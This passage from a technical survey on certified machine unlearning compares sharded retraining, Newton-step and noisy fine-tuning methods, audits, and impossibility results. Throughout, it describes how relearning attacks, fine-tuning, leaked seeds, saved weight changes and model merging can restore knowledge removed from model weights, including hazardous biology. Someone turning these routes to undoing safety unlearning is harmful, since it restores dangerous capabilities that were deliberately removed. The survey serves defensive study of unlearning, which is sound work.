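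Medicine is also a much broader subject than the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. It ranges from anatomy to drug research and shares much of its language with the biology that remains in the corpus, so a filtered model starts with a lot of relevant knowledge. The questions in the biology study often depend on one specific finding, such as which mutations appeared in a bird flu experiment. Knowing some of these facts may not help much with the others, as with atypical pictures. Many of the answers were probably in the attack data, but two passes at a low learning rate may not be enough for a model to memorise them.

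Model size does not seem to explain the difference. In *DETER*, the number of tokens needed to relearn after filtering alone fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as the models grew ninefold. If that trend continued, a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters would relearn at least as fast as these models. But that size range is too narrow to be confident about this, and the biology models also trained on over 25 times as many tokens as the largest medical one.

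The quality of the filters is harder to compare. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocked terms from the collection of papers they used for the attack, and the test questions also came partly from those papers. Their filter was therefore well matched to the test and may have removed nearly everything that would have helped the model with these particular questions. The medical classifier learned from labelled web pages, while the attack and the main test used journal articles. It also let through roughly 1% of medical pages, which the model learned from before the attack.

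Neither study used both measures on the same large model. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can repeat the attack at higher learning rates and record both the loss on unseen biology papers and the accuracy on questions.

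## Which methods deliver a guarantee, and does it cover the weights?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch without the blocked documents, which is exact unlearning of those documents and requires a full training run. Several methods provide a guarantee with less compute, but each involves a tradeoff. A guarantee that covers only the model's answers doesn't limit relearning by an attacker who downloads the model and fine-tunes its weights.

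### Sharded training

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA, a training method in which each item can affect only a small part of the result. The developer splits the training set into shards, perhaps 20, and trains a separate model on each. The developer cuts each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. The models vote or average their predictions to answer a question.

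To delete an item, the developer finds the shard and slice that hold it, loads the model copy saved just before training on that slice, and retrains from there without the item. The other 19 models were not trained on the item, so they don't change. In a simple version with ten slices per shard, each used once, deleting a random item means repeating 5.5 slices on average, or just under 3% of the original training.

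The guarantee is exact and needs no assumption about the loss or the network, because the developer retrains everything the item influenced. The reference, though, is the same sharded training run on D\F, which can be a much weaker system than one model trained on all the data, since each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of it. The developer must also assign items to shards without using the content of those later deleted, and must not start the models from a network already trained on F. If all 20 started as copies of a language model pretrained on F, the guarantee would cover only the training after that.

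SISA saves little retraining when the forget set is large and scattered. A hundred randomly placed deletions affect 19.9 of the 20 shards on average, usually in an early slice, so the developer repeats almost all of the training. Removing a subject such as virology would involve thousands of documents. A developer who foresaw the request could put all the virology documents in one shard, but a developer who can identify those documents before training can also leave them out.

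### A Newton step plus noise

Guo and colleagues start from a single trained model and calculate where its weights should go once an example has been deleted. Suppose someone fits a line through the origin to the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 10) and (4, 8) by minimising half the squared error. The slope is 2.4. After (3, 10) is deleted, the error on the other three points is no longer at its minimum: at a slope of 2.4 its gradient is 8.4 and its curvature is 21. A Newton step moves the weight by the gradient divided by the curvature, which is 0.4, and arrives at 2, exactly where retraining would end. With many weights, the step is

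w′ = w − H⁻¹g

where w holds the old weights, g is the gradient of the loss on the retained data, and H is the matrix of its curvatures.

One step is enough here because squared error is a parabola. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, has a loss that is not quite a parabola, so the step ends near the retrained weights and leaves a small gradient r. Guo and colleagues hide r with noise. During the original training, the developer adds a random term b·w to the loss, where w is the weights. The corrected model is then exactly the model that retraining would have produced with b − r in place of b. When b varies much more widely than the largest possible r, b − r is almost as likely a draw as b, so the corrected and retrained models have nearly the same distribution. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the spread of b has to be about five times the bound on r.

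The proof needs a convex loss with a penalty on large weights, so that there is only one minimum to move to. It also needs limits on the gradients and on how quickly the curvature changes, to bound r. The method applies only to models trained with the noise from the start. Errors from successive deletions add up, and once they exceed what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain.

Neural networks break the main assumption because their loss has many minima, and retraining may settle in a different one. They are also too large, since H has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, or 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights. The usual workaround, according to Koloskova and colleagues, is to freeze a network pretrained on public data and apply unlearning only to its last layer or layers. The certificate then covers the whole model because the frozen part was not trained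 on the private data. This does not remove hazardous knowledge that the frozen part learned from the public data.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning requires no assumption about the loss. It shrinks the original weights, then trains on the retained data with clipped gradients and added noise. A variant clips the weights instead of the gradients at every step. Each noisy step then multiplies δ by a constant smaller than one, so about a dozen steps are enough to reach δ = 0.00001, though each may need more noise. Both versions require plain gradient descent during unlearning, because momentum would carry over information from earlier steps, but the original training may have used any optimiser. The proof also covers a series of deletion requests, provided that later requests do not depend on the results of earlier ones.

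The networks in the main experiments had only about 4,000 parameters for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning with ε = 1 reached 30% accuracy in four epochs, where retraining took six, and 50% in 23 epochs, where retraining took 30. It therefore needed about a third fewer epochs than retraining at 30% accuracy, but only about a quarter fewer at 50%. A cruder method, which shrinks the weights once and adds all the noise at once, reached 50% in 25 epochs.

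It is doubtful that much of that advantage comes from the original model. In the plotted run, accuracy fell to almost zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that some of the earlier training survived. But at the settings they report for this run, every step halves the weights before adding noise, so 30 steps shrink the original weights' direct contribution about a billionfold. The noise vector added at each step also has a norm of about 35, while the original weights' norm was at most 20. Some information may survive through the gradients, but the noisy steps may mostly have supplied a good starting point for further training.

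The noise reduces accuracy more in larger networks. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of fine-tuning. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping keeps the useful part of each step at a fixed length. In a network with millions of weights, the noise is therefore much larger than the useful part.

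The paper's remedy is to divide the weights into orthogonal blocks and treat one block at a time with the others frozen. The noise variance per coordinate stays the same, but with four blocks, each step disturbs only a quarter of the coordinates and the noise vector is half as long. The blocks' privacy losses add up, so each block gets a share of the total budget. After the last block, the developer fine-tunes the whole network as usual.

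The paper also relaxes the starting assumption. It calibrates the noise to the distance between the model trained on all the data and the model trained only on the retained data, using the same random seeds for both, rather than allowing for any two models whose weight vectors have limited length. The table shows results from both papers.

| Method | Network and data | ε | After unlearning | For comparison |
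|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 20,000 parameters, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 50% in 23 epochs | Retraining: 50% in 30 epochs |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Three-layer head on a frozen ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 85% in 9 epochs | Retraining takes about 10% longer |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 4.36 million parameters, MNIST | 75 | 14.2% | Retraining: 89.3% |
| Block by block | 4.36 million parameters, MNIST | 75 | 88.1% | Retraining: 89.3% |
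| Block by block | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 88.5% | About 88% before unlearning |
| Block by block | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 165,000 | 83.8% | Retraining: 85.3% |

The three block-by-block rows have good accuracy but poor guarantees. At ε = 30, the smallest of the three values, the multiplier e^ε is about ten trillion, and at ε = 165,000 it has more than 71,000 digits. The ResNet-18's certificate rules out nothing, although the model was back in use within a minute, compared with 44 minutes for retraining.

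The difference between ViT-Tiny and ResNet-18 comes largely from the measured distance between the two training runs, which was 0.25 for ViT-Tiny with a random tenth of the data deleted, and 50 for ResNet-18. The noise variance needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of this distance. ViT-Tiny started from pretrained weights, which probably moved little, whereas ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 182 epochs.

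Even the smaller values of ε depend on an estimate of the distance. That estimate is a cautious value, such as a high quantile, from ten pairs of training runs. If the true distance is twice the estimate, the main part of the privacy loss quadruples. Ten pairs also cannot show that larger distances are as rare as δ = 0.00001 would require. Proofs limit the distance for convex losses and some simple networks, but none covers deep networks in general.

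### Auditing the guarantees

An audit can expose a false guarantee. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, divide a pool of candidate data into batches, include a random half in the training data, train a model and then unlearn that half. An auditor who sees only the unlearned model guesses which batches were in the training data. If unlearning worked, the guesses should be little better than chance. Over repeated runs, the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε at a chosen confidence level.

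In tests on CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare text, certified methods, including the weight-clipping version of noisy fine-tuning, gave very small lower bounds on ε, consistent with their proofs. Uncertified methods, including gradient ascent on the forget set and plain fine-tuning on the retained data, often gave lower bounds above 50 or 60, which rule out any certificate with a useful ε.

The size of the gap depends partly on the test. The auditor needs large batches to find any signal in a certified model, but larger batches mean fewer of them, which lowers the highest bound the audit can report. A small bound therefore only weakly supports a certificate, though a bound of 50 is strong evidence against one. The audit also tests for membership in the training data, and does not test whether fine-tuning can restore what was unlearned.

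### What the guarantee covers

SISA, noisy fine-tuning and the Newton method all give guarantees on the distribution of the weights. Each guarantee also covers everything an attacker can compute from the weights, including the result of fine-tuning, so it bounds an attack's success.

A weaker guarantee covers only outputs. For example, it might ensure that the model's answers to a list of questions have almost the same distribution as a retrained model's. It protects against someone who can only send prompts, as long as it covers those prompts. If it applies to each answer separately, it weakens with every further question, because the values of ε add up.

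Gunn gives an example of an outputs-only method. During training, the provider stores compressed information about how the model would change if data were left out. Given documents to delete and a question about the model, the provider uses this information to predict the answer for a retrained model, without retraining. The proof requires that the answer not depend too sharply on small changes to the data. Gunn tested this on microgpt, a very small language model trained on names, by predicting its loss on "max" if the 18 names containing the letter x had been left out. The predictions were close. But the method does not produce a retrained model. The provider still holds weights trained on the deleted names, and anyone who obtained them could fine-tune them like any other original model. Gunn cautions that predicting a retrained model's behaviour is not a complete solution to unlearning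 and, applied naively, can harm privacy.

A guarantee on outputs cannot be turned into one on weights, because fine-tuning uses information that the outputs do not show. Suppose a model with weights a and b predicts y = abx. If a = 0, it predicts 0 for every x whether b is 5 or 0.1, so no queries could tell the two versions apart. An attacker then fine-tunes each version on the single point (1, 2), with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.04. After one step, the model with b = 5 has a = 0.4 and predicts exactly 2x, while the model with b = 0.1 has a = 0.008 and predicts 0.0008x.

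The same problem arises when the attacker never sees the weights but pays a company to fine-tune its model. Fine-tuning still changes the weights, so a guarantee about the model's answers before fine-tuning does not apply to its answers afterward.

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2021) describes a method that unlearns by continuing gradient descent on the retained data and adding noise to the published copy of the model. The paper distinguishes a guarantee that covers only what the provider publishes from a stricter one that covers everything the provider stores, including the noise-free weights, which are a convenient starting point for the next deletion. The weaker guarantee does not protect against someone who steals the stored weights.

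With SISA, a deleted item's influence remains in the copies saved after that item entered training, and with noisy fine-tuning it remains in the original model. A developer who keeps these files has to keep them secret. If the developer has already published the original weights, they cannot be recalled, and an attacker will start from them. The initial random weights and the order in which the data arrived can safely be revealed. The auditor in the study by Sarmasarkar and colleagues knew both, and the certificates they tested remain valid against someone who does.

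### Matching a retrained model's outputs

The two-weight model is contrived, but the same thing happens in language models. In two settings, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model to imitate a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly and then tested whether it relearned at the same speed.

In the language setting, the retained data were English web pages and the forget set was Korean web pages. The original model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of each language. The retrained model had the same design but trained only on the English tokens. In the arithmetic setting, the retained data were addition and subtraction problems, and the forget set was multiplication and division problems. The original and retrained models also trained on English text, and the retrained model got extra English text in place of the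 forget set.

The researchers then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher was the retrained model. One student was the original model, which knew Korean or multiplication, and the other had the same design but started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher on the retained data and the forget set, and their measured difference from the teacher's probabilities fell almost to zero. Judged by its outputs on that text, the student that started as the original model appeared to have unlearned perfectly.

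The attacker then fine-tuned all three on the forget set for 500 steps, at several learning rates. For each number of steps, the researchers kept the learning rate that recovered the most. The student that started as the original model relearned Korean and multiplication much faster than the retrained model. The student that started from random weights relearned them at nearly the same pace as the retrained model. This order was the same at every learning rate.

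The attack used the forget set itself, so some of the progress was ordinary learning, but only the student that had once known the material was ahead of the retrained model. The students differed only in their weights, so the cause must lie there. Siddiqui and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where an unlearned network with a good score was still in the same region of weight space as the original.

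The experiment has limits. The models matched nearly perfectly on the text the researchers used, but they might have differed on other text. The models were also small, and English and Korean are easier to separate than, say, virology and the rest of biology. Neither the models' size nor the choice of languages explains why two students that matched the same teacher on the same text relearned at such different speeds.

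### Distillation as a way to protect the weights

In practice, a developer has no retrained model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues also tried distilling from models made by uncertified unlearning. They made each teacher with gradient difference, RMU, or a method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words on the forget set. They then distilled each one into a student that started from random weights.

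In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some students came close to the retrained model. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor. That teacher scored 62% on the retained problems and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher trained to spread its predictions. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering would need labels for all of it. However, the student has to be trained from scratch.

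To reduce the compute needed, they mixed the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then trained the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's original outputs. More noise makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes more training to repair. On the synthetic tasks, the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. They also report better resistance on the WMDP questions.

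None of these models has a certificate, but by the post-processing argument a distilled student could have one. A student that starts from random weights and learns only from a teacher's outputs is a function of those outputs. If the outputs used in distillation had a joint guarantee, it would cover the student's weights and the result of any later attack on them. The text given to the teacher would also have to be independent of F, but in these experiments it included the forget set. The guarantee would not extend to a student that starts from the original weights, because those weights already depend on F.

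### What no method can do

Gunn proves that no unlearning algorithm can both have a certificate valid for every training procedure and make real use of the trained model. This result applies to noisy fine-tuning as Koloskova and colleagues first described it. It holds for any notion of closeness, including computational indistinguishability, which counts only tests that are feasible to run. Weakening the guarantee in that way therefore does not restore the computational savings.

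A proof that an unlearning method does better than retraining has to use facts about how the original model was trained. SISA prescribes the training, and the Newton method relies on a convex loss and on noise that the developer added in advance. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* uses the measured distance between training runs. It describes its argument against worst-case certificates as a tension rather than an impossibility, because retraining to a slightly lower standard might sometimes be much faster than retraining to the full standard.

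A certificate may also be impossible when developers have the trained model and the forget set but no longer hold the retained data, as Radić and colleagues show. Datasets that give the same trained model can need different models after the same deletion, as with the two pairs of points that both gave a slope of 2. Training has discarded the information needed to distinguish those datasets, so developers may be unable to certify the result.

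A simple case shows how large ε must be. Suppose 100 datasets give the same trained model, but retraining after the same deletion gives 100 different models. The unlearning algorithm receives identical inputs every time, so its output distribution is always the same, and it produces at least one of the 100 correct models with probability at most 1%. Retraining produces that model with certainty, so the certificate requires 1 ≤ 0.01·e^ε + δ, and ε must be at least 4.6. For a hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, the correct models can be arbitrarily far apart. Radić and colleagues prove that no finite ε then holds for all datasets, unless the method also severely degrades models when no deletion has been requested.

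A model could avoid the problem by storing more information about its training data. By one calculation, supporting deletions of up to m examples can require it to store on the order of m times as much as ordinary learning does. A developer who has lost the corpus can therefore use this approach only if they planned for deletions before training.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, examine methods that use only gradients on the forget set, such as gradient ascent, applied to models trained on different datasets in stages. They train two linear models on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then apply the same gradient ascent to both. Each step multiplies the part of their difference that lies along the forgotten data by a factor greater than 1. With a single weight, one forgotten example at x = 1 and a step size of 0.05,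 the factor is 1.1, so after 50 steps the gap between the models is 117 times as wide. Retraining gives one target, so once the gap is wide enough, at least one of the models must miss it.

The method still fails if each unlearned model is compared with a target retrained in its own order, because the distance between the two targets is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing.

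In practice developers stop gradient ascent early, so Yu and colleagues also tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, placing the safety data first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the safety data with gradient ascent or one of two refinements of it. They measured forgetting as the fall in the average log probability of refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you". After one epoch of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the fall was 14.9 when the safety data had come first and 2.9 when the safety data had come last. The most recently learned data were usually the slowest to unlearn. The training order also changed the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than 20 percentage points.

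The theorem's definition of equivalence compares only predictions, so a method that fails it cannot match in weights either. The theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or come with a certificate. It does cover the least resource-intensive way of unlearning in a language model, which requires only the model and the documents to forget.

### Large language models

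The certified unlearning experiments by Koloskova and colleagues and the experiments on block-by-block unlearning used only image classifiers, the largest of which, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters. For models with billions of parameters, the nearest thing to a guarantee is retraining, as in the 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

Koloskova and colleagues list the number of parameters as a limitation of their method. If every weight received the same noise, the noise vector in a model with 6.9 billion parameters would be about 590 times as long as in their 20,000-parameter network, while clipping would hold each learning step to the same length. To keep the noise in each step as short as in the small network, a developer would have to split the model into 345,000 blocks and treat them one at a time.

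A certificate is more realistic for a small part of a language model. A bank might freeze a public model, train a few added weights on its customers' letters, and later unlearn one customer from the added weights. The certificate would cover the combined weights as long as that customer's letters had never been in the public model's training data. It would not cover hazardous knowledge acquired in pretraining, because that knowledge is in the frozen weights.

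## When does later fine-tuning weaken a guarantee?

Fine-tuning does not weaken an (ε, δ) guarantee on a model's weights, however long it runs, because it is a calculation on the released weights. But a developer can lose the protection in several ways. Some proofs limit only the distance between two sets of weights, which fine-tuning can increase. Whoever continues the training may have access to more than the released model. The proof may rely on an assumption that is false for the network, and further deletions can use up the guarantee. The guarantee also covers a random procedure, but the developer publishes only one of its results.

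### How the distance between weights grows

Many certified methods first prove that the unlearned weights u lie close to the retrained weights v, then rely on noise to turn closeness into a certificate. Suppose someone fine-tunes both models on the same data in the same order, before any noise is present. Each step is G(w) = w − η∇f(w), where η is the step size and ∇f is the gradient of the loss. By the triangle inequality,

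‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + η‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖

A loss is β-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. The last term is then at most ηβ‖u − v‖, so

‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ (1 + ηβ)‖u − v‖

After t steps, the bound is (1 + ηβ)^t times the original distance. Each gradient step on the concave loss f(w) = −½βw² multiplies every distance by exactly 1 + ηβ, so smoothness alone cannot give a better bound.

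*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses this factor, along with smaller ones for convex and strongly convex losses, to bound how much a single training example can change a model. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, though it may have flat parts), the distance does not grow as long as η is at most 2/β. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηβγ/(β + γ), as long as η is at most 2/(β + γ). The table shows the bound for a starting distance of 1 and ηβ = 0.01.

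| Loss | Factor per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, any shape | 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| Smooth and convex | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strongly convex, γ = β/10 | 0.9991 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

Convexity keeps two models close during fine-tuning only if the steps are small, and an attacker can choose large ones. On a parabola with curvature β, each gradient step of size 3/β overshoots the minimum and doubles the distance between the models, so ten steps multiply it by about 1,000.

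A certificate still holds after this stretching because the noise stretches too. Suppose the developer adds noise before fine-tuning, with a standard deviation five times the distance between u and v. On the hill-shaped loss, each fine-tuning step multiplies both the distance and the noise by 1.01, so the ratio stays at five to one and the two models remain equally hard to tell apart. If the developer instead continues training the noise-free weights and adds noise at the end, the noise has to be scaled to the stretched distance. For the same ε, 1,000 steps at ηβ = 0.01 could then require 21,000 times as much noise.

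Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, analyse two methods that add noise only at the end. Descent-to-Delete continues from the final model and trains on the retained data. Rewind-to-Delete goes back to a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of training and takes K steps on the retained data. Without the noise, Descent-to-Delete is the "fine-tuning" baseline in most unlearning papers. Mu and Klabjan prove a certificate for Descent-to-Delete only when the loss is strongly convex, which rules out neural networks.

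Rewinding has a proof for non-convex losses, but the stretching makes the bound expensive. In the earlier paper *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), which covers training on the full dataset at every step, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights is at most

(2mG/(βn)) · ((1 + ηβn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηβ)^K

Here the developer deletes m of n examples, G limits the size of the gradients, and T is the number of training steps. The first power measures how far apart training with the deleted data has moved the models by the checkpoint, and the second measures how much the K unlearning steps can widen that gap. With ηβ = 0.01, T = 1,000 and 1% of the data deleted, repeating half of the training lowers the bound by only 5.5% compared with repeating none, and repeating nine tenths lowers it by 42%. The bound reaches zero only when the developer repeats all of the training. The true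 distance may be far smaller, but the developer has to set the noise according to the bound.

Training on random batches also increases the noise required. Mu and Klabjan can bound the distance between the two runs only on average, so they use Markov's inequality to limit how often it is much larger. The required noise is then 1/√δ times what it would be if the same bound always held, or about 316 times at δ = 0.00001.

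### Noise in later training

Later training can also strengthen a guarantee if each step adds fresh noise. Consider two models with one weight each, which differ by 0.2 and each carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. With δ = 0.00001, the usual formula for Gaussian noise multiplies the ratio of distance to noise by 4.84, which gives ε = 0.97. If each further step adds independent noise of the same size and leaves distances unchanged, the total noise has a standard deviation of 2 after three steps, and ε falls to 0.48. After 99 steps, ε is 0.10.

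If each step stretches distances by 1%, ε still falls but levels off near 0.14 because the original gap grows along with the noise. If each step shrinks distances, ε falls towards zero much faster. Noisy fine-tuning relies on this effect to certify a model.

An attacker has no reason to add noise that hides the deleted data, so the improvement comes only from training that the developer controls. The improvement also applies only to people who see the final model and none of the intermediate ones. Anyone who downloaded the model before the developer added the extra noise still has a copy with ε = 0.97.

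### Information beyond the released weights

The post-processing argument covers any function of the unlearned model U. If an attack also uses a second source S that depends on the forget set, a certificate for U alone does not limit the attack, because it is a function of both U and S. For example, S could be a copy of the original model. If that model memorised a customer's access code, an attacker with the copy can prompt it for the code.

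The second source can also be a file that contains no information about the deleted data by itself. For example, if a developer certifies a model by adding random noise and later publishes the random seed, anyone can regenerate the noise, subtract it, and recover the uncertified weights.

Developers keep several kinds of files that can undo unlearning in this way. Rewind-to-Delete needs a checkpoint trained on the full dataset. An optimiser's saved state contains averages of past gradients, including gradients from the forget set. AdamW usually multiplies its running average of squared gradients by 0.999 at each step, so a gradient from 1,000 steps ago still has 37% of its original weight. A developer who resumes training from unlearned weights with the old optimiser state brings back some information about the forget set.

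The record of what unlearning changed is just as sensitive. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* recommends saving the weight change that its method computes, so that the developer can reapply it if later training weakens the effect. But anyone with both the unlearned weights and the saved change can subtract the change from the weights to recover the original model.

Merging models has a similar effect, since averaging an unlearned model with the original reverses half of every weight change made by unlearning. Text generated by the original model can also carry deleted information. If a company fine-tunes the unlearned model on conversations the original wrote, and some of them repeat a deleted address, the unlearned model learns it again. Fine-tuning on text that never depended on F leaves the certificate intact.

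### When the proof's assumptions fail

A certificate may not hold if the network violates its assumptions. The growth factor (1 + ηβ) assumes a smooth loss, but many networks use functions with sharp corners, where the gradient jumps. For example, the loss −|w| has an upward-pointing corner at zero. Two models with weights 0.001 and −0.001 are almost identical, but one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves them to 0.101 and −0.101, making the distance between them 101 times as large. No finite β bounds this growth for every pair of starting weights, so a developer who had assumed β = 1 would have added far too little noise.

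Koloskova and colleagues avoid this problem by clipping, which the code enforces regardless of the loss's shape. Mu and Klabjan consider their noisy reference model a weaker standard than the output of the original training method.

The guarantee in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* assumes that the distance between the original and retrained models is at most the paper's estimate. If this assumption fails in a fraction ρ of paired training runs, removing it from the guarantee raises δ to δ + ρ. With ρ = 0.1, an attack that never works on a retrained model could work on a tenth of unlearned ones, so the guarantee would be nearly useless for protecting a random secret, however small ε is.

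The paper also proves that this type of analysis requires a minimum amount of noise per step, below which no number of steps gives a certificate. It notes that a different proof might require less noise, but until someone finds one, a developer who goes below the minimum to preserve accuracy has an uncertified method.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* has the same gap. Its update approximates retraining for a linear model that has finished training on a strictly convex loss. For language models, the paper treats the network as locally linear, which introduces an error of unknown size, and claims no guarantee. In its tests, fine-tuning on various datasets weakened the unlearning. Adding the saved weight change again often restored it, and this worked consistently better than re-adding the weight changes from other methods. A company that sells fine-tuning could repeat this after every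 customer's job, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights will not.

*The Unseen Threat* measured how quickly image classifiers relearn. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed half of the images in one class, and counted the epochs of fine-tuning until the model's loss on the removed images was within 5% of the original model's. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Error on removed images before relearning | Epochs to relearn |
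|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9.5% | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 0% | 0.2 |
| The same with noise at each step | 10.7% | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images plus gradient ascent on removed ones | 14.0% | 1.0 |

The model made with gradient ascent got more of the removed images wrong than the retrained model did, yet it relearned them in a single epoch, so its weights still held information that its errors had hidden. The model trained with noise took about as long to relearn the images as the retrained model, as a certificate would require, although the time varied widely between runs (standard deviation 14.6 epochs). The difference between 0.2 and 20.7 epochs suggests that most of the resistance to relearning came from the noise, since the two methods otherwise use the same data in the same way.

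### Repeated and adaptive deletion

Certificates can weaken when deletion requests keep coming. Suppose a method guarantees (ε, δ) for each request, provided that it starts from a model trained on the current data. After the first deletion, it starts instead from an unlearned model that is only within (ε, δ) of such a model. By post-processing, the second deletion preserves that gap, and then it adds its own. After two requests the limit is

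Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[R ∈ T] + (1 + e^ε)δ

After k requests, the first term is multiplied by e^(kε). At ε = 0.1 per request, kε reaches 3 after 30 requests, which makes the guarantee too loose to help much against most relearning attacks. Noisy fine-tuning avoids this sum because its certificate holds for any two starting models within the clipping limit, but the developer must do another noisy run each time.

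Deletion requests can also invalidate a proof. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many deletion proofs assume people choose what to delete without looking at the published models. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives a realistic case where this assumption fails. Security researchers show that a published model leaks data about a minority group, and members of that group then ask for deletion. Their requests depend on the model, and therefore on the random choices made in training it.

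SISA shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a developer assigns each of 20 people's records at random to one of two shards, ten land in each, and the developer publishes the model trained on each shard. A model usually fits its own shard's records better, so an observer can work out who is in the first shard. If all ten of those people ask for deletion, SISA leaves the first shard empty and keeps the other ten records in the second. Retraining would assign those ten records at random again, and the probability that all of them land in the second shard is only 1 in 1,024. This "exact" method therefore needs an ε of at least 6.9 to cover this case, and at least 69 if 100 records remain.

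*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* demonstrated such failures experimentally, with deletion sequences that pushed the resulting models far from the retrained ones. It also proves, as *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes, that differential privacy can fix the problem by limiting how much the published models reveal about the random choices made in training, so that deletion requests are nearly independent of those choices. In the experiments, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to defeat the particular sequences used. The 2026 paper notes that definitions that ignore adaptive requests are still popular.

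For relearning, this failure is less serious than a leftover copy of the data would be. No weight in the example depends on the contents of the deleted records, so fine-tuning cannot recover those contents. Evidence of whose records were deleted does survive, but that matters more for privacy than for hazardous knowledge.

### Continued learning

Developers often keep training a model on new data after a deletion. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, give a theory of certified unlearning for continual learning. In this setting, a model learns a sequence of tasks, and the developer may not be able to keep all the earlier data. Training on each new task minimises its loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − w_old‖², for moving away from the previous weights. The unlearned model is compared with one trained in the same way on the same sequence without the deleted tasks.

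If no gradient is longer than L, skipping a task creates a gap of at most L/λ between the two models, because one task can move the weights by at most that much. Each later task that stays in the sequence multiplies this bound by ρ = λ/(μ + λ), where μ is the lowest curvature of the loss in the region that training visits. The bounds for all deleted tasks add up, and the noise in the published model has to grow in proportion to the total.

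The sign of μ determines whether later learning shrinks or increases the bound for a deleted task. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the loss is locally convex and ρ is about 0.91, so the bound falls to 39% of its original value after ten further tasks and to 0.9% after 50. With μ = −0.1, ρ is about 1.11, and the bound grows 2.9 times after ten tasks and 194 times after 50. The certificate remains valid in both cases if the developer adds enough noise, but when μ is negative, the noise needed would eventually ruin the model.

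A larger λ helps preserve old tasks but works against deletion, because it keeps the model close to what it learned earlier, including what the developer now wants to remove. At μ = 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 10 makes each task's initial gap ten times smaller, but the gap then shrinks so much more slowly that the bound is seven times larger after 50 tasks.

Hu, Duan and Zhang compare two methods. "Natural forgetting" leaves the weights alone and adds noise to the published copy, assuming that training on later tasks has removed most of the deleted task's influence. The other method stores curvature information about each task and uses it to correct the weights, much like a Newton step. The researchers split CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks and trained a small classifier of about 420,000 weights on top of a pretrained ResNet-18. At the end, the distance from the retrained model was 0.047 for natural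 forgetting, against a bound of 0.090, and 0.004 for the main version of the correction, against a bound of 0.022. The corrected models had accuracy close to that of retraining even with noise set from the looser bound.

The order of requests also affected the error. In one sequence, each request named only tasks learned since the previous request. In another, requests named older tasks, which had already influenced the later corrections. Both sequences deleted the same tasks, but the final error was about twice as large in the second.

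The theorem's bound can fail when the loss has a corner, because training can push apart two models that start on either side of it. The theory assumes limits on the curvature at almost every point, and Hu, Duan and Zhang argue that corners do not matter because they take up no volume. For example, with λ = 1 and a task loss of −|w|, whose curvature is zero everywhere except at the corner, a model at 0.001 moves to 1.001 and a model at −0.001 moves to −1.001. The gap is then 2.002, but the theorem's limit for a single deleted task in this case is 1. The result therefore needs a stronger condition for networks with such corners, although the distances measured in the experiments stayed within the bounds.

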